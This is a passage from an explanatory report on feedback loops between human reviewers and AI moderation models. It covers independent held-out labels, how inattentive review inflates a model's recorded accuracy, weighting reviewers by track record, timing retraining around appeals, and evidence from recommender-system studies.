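For each decision, the company should record whether the reviewer had seen the model's answer, what that answer was, and which version of the model gave it. Otherwise it can't tell which labels the model may have influenced. Training on labels from reviewers who hadn't seen the model's answer can lower the loop gain. The company should keep some of these labels out of training so that it has an independent test for each new model.

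Without such a test, careless reviewing can look like progress. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 reports. Reviewers fix 12 of its 20 errors and wrongly overrule 4 of its right answers, so they disagree with it 16 times and its recorded accuracy is 84%. Later, tired reviewers fix only 4 errors and overrule 1.6 right answers on average. The model's recorded accuracy rises to 94.4%, although the model hasn't changed and the team's real accuracy has fallen from 88% to 82.4%.

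Fresh labels cost extra work, and the people who give them may have picked up a bias from using the model on other cases.

The company can also give more weight to reviewers and models with a good track record, as long as it judges them on independently checked cases, and on enough of them. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 4 points after 100 checked cases, so a score of 90% could be partly luck. If reviewers' true accuracy varies around a mean of 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best estimate for that reviewer is

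80 + 10 × 25/(25 + 16) ≈ 86%

where 25 and 16 are the squares of 5 and 4. Weights based on 86% rather than 90% are less likely to give a lucky reviewer too much influence. The company should also keep separate records for different kinds of cases, since someone who is good at spotting spam may be poor at judging harassment.

Updates should wait until the results they depend on are known. Suppose a moderation team wrongly removes 100 posts, and appeals eventually reverse 60 of these decisions, but only 15 within the first month. A model retrained after one month learns from 85 wrong removals, while one retrained after all the appeals learns from 40. Cursor could update its coding model every few hours because users respond to suggested edits quickly, but a team with slow appeals can't safely update that often.

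After a large change, the company should wait for its results before making another, because frequent corrections based on old results can overshoot. Waiting leaves known errors in place for longer, so the company may need a temporary rule for urgent ones.

### Which measures have been tested?

Randomised experiments with people and AI advice support judging first, but mostly over short sessions. The other measures rely more on theory or on evidence from neighbouring settings:

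| Measure | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks | Find fewer errors than checking risky cases | Sampling theory |
| Prioritising risky cases | Misses errors that look safe | Surveys of use, not of effect |
| Regular unaided practice | Lower accuracy or extra time | Expert advice; mixed results on skill loss in colonoscopy |
| Judging first | Time, and some rejected good advice | Randomised experiments with people and AI advice |
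| Withholding the AI's answer | Lower accuracy on withheld cases | Standard experimental method; the Polish centres used a similar split |
| Separate fresh labels | Extra human work | Theory and retraining simulations |
| Weighting by track record | Needs known answers | Experiments with groups of people; X limits AI writers by approval |
| Slower updates | Known errors last longer | Theory |

X's quotas operate in a real human-AI collective, but there is no published comparison with a version of X without them.

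The largest body of evidence on retraining loops comes from recommender systems. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 studies that tested a remedy for bias while the model kept learning from data that its own outputs had influenced. Of the 24, 22 were on recommender systems. Fourteen of the 24 used only simulations, and ten included tests on live users.

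More than half of the 24 studies measured only performance, such as how often users clicked, so they don't show whether the remedy made the system fairer. Stoecker and colleagues also cite simulations in which remedies worked at first but failed after many rounds of retraining. Those remedies would have looked successful in an experiment with a single session or a single update.
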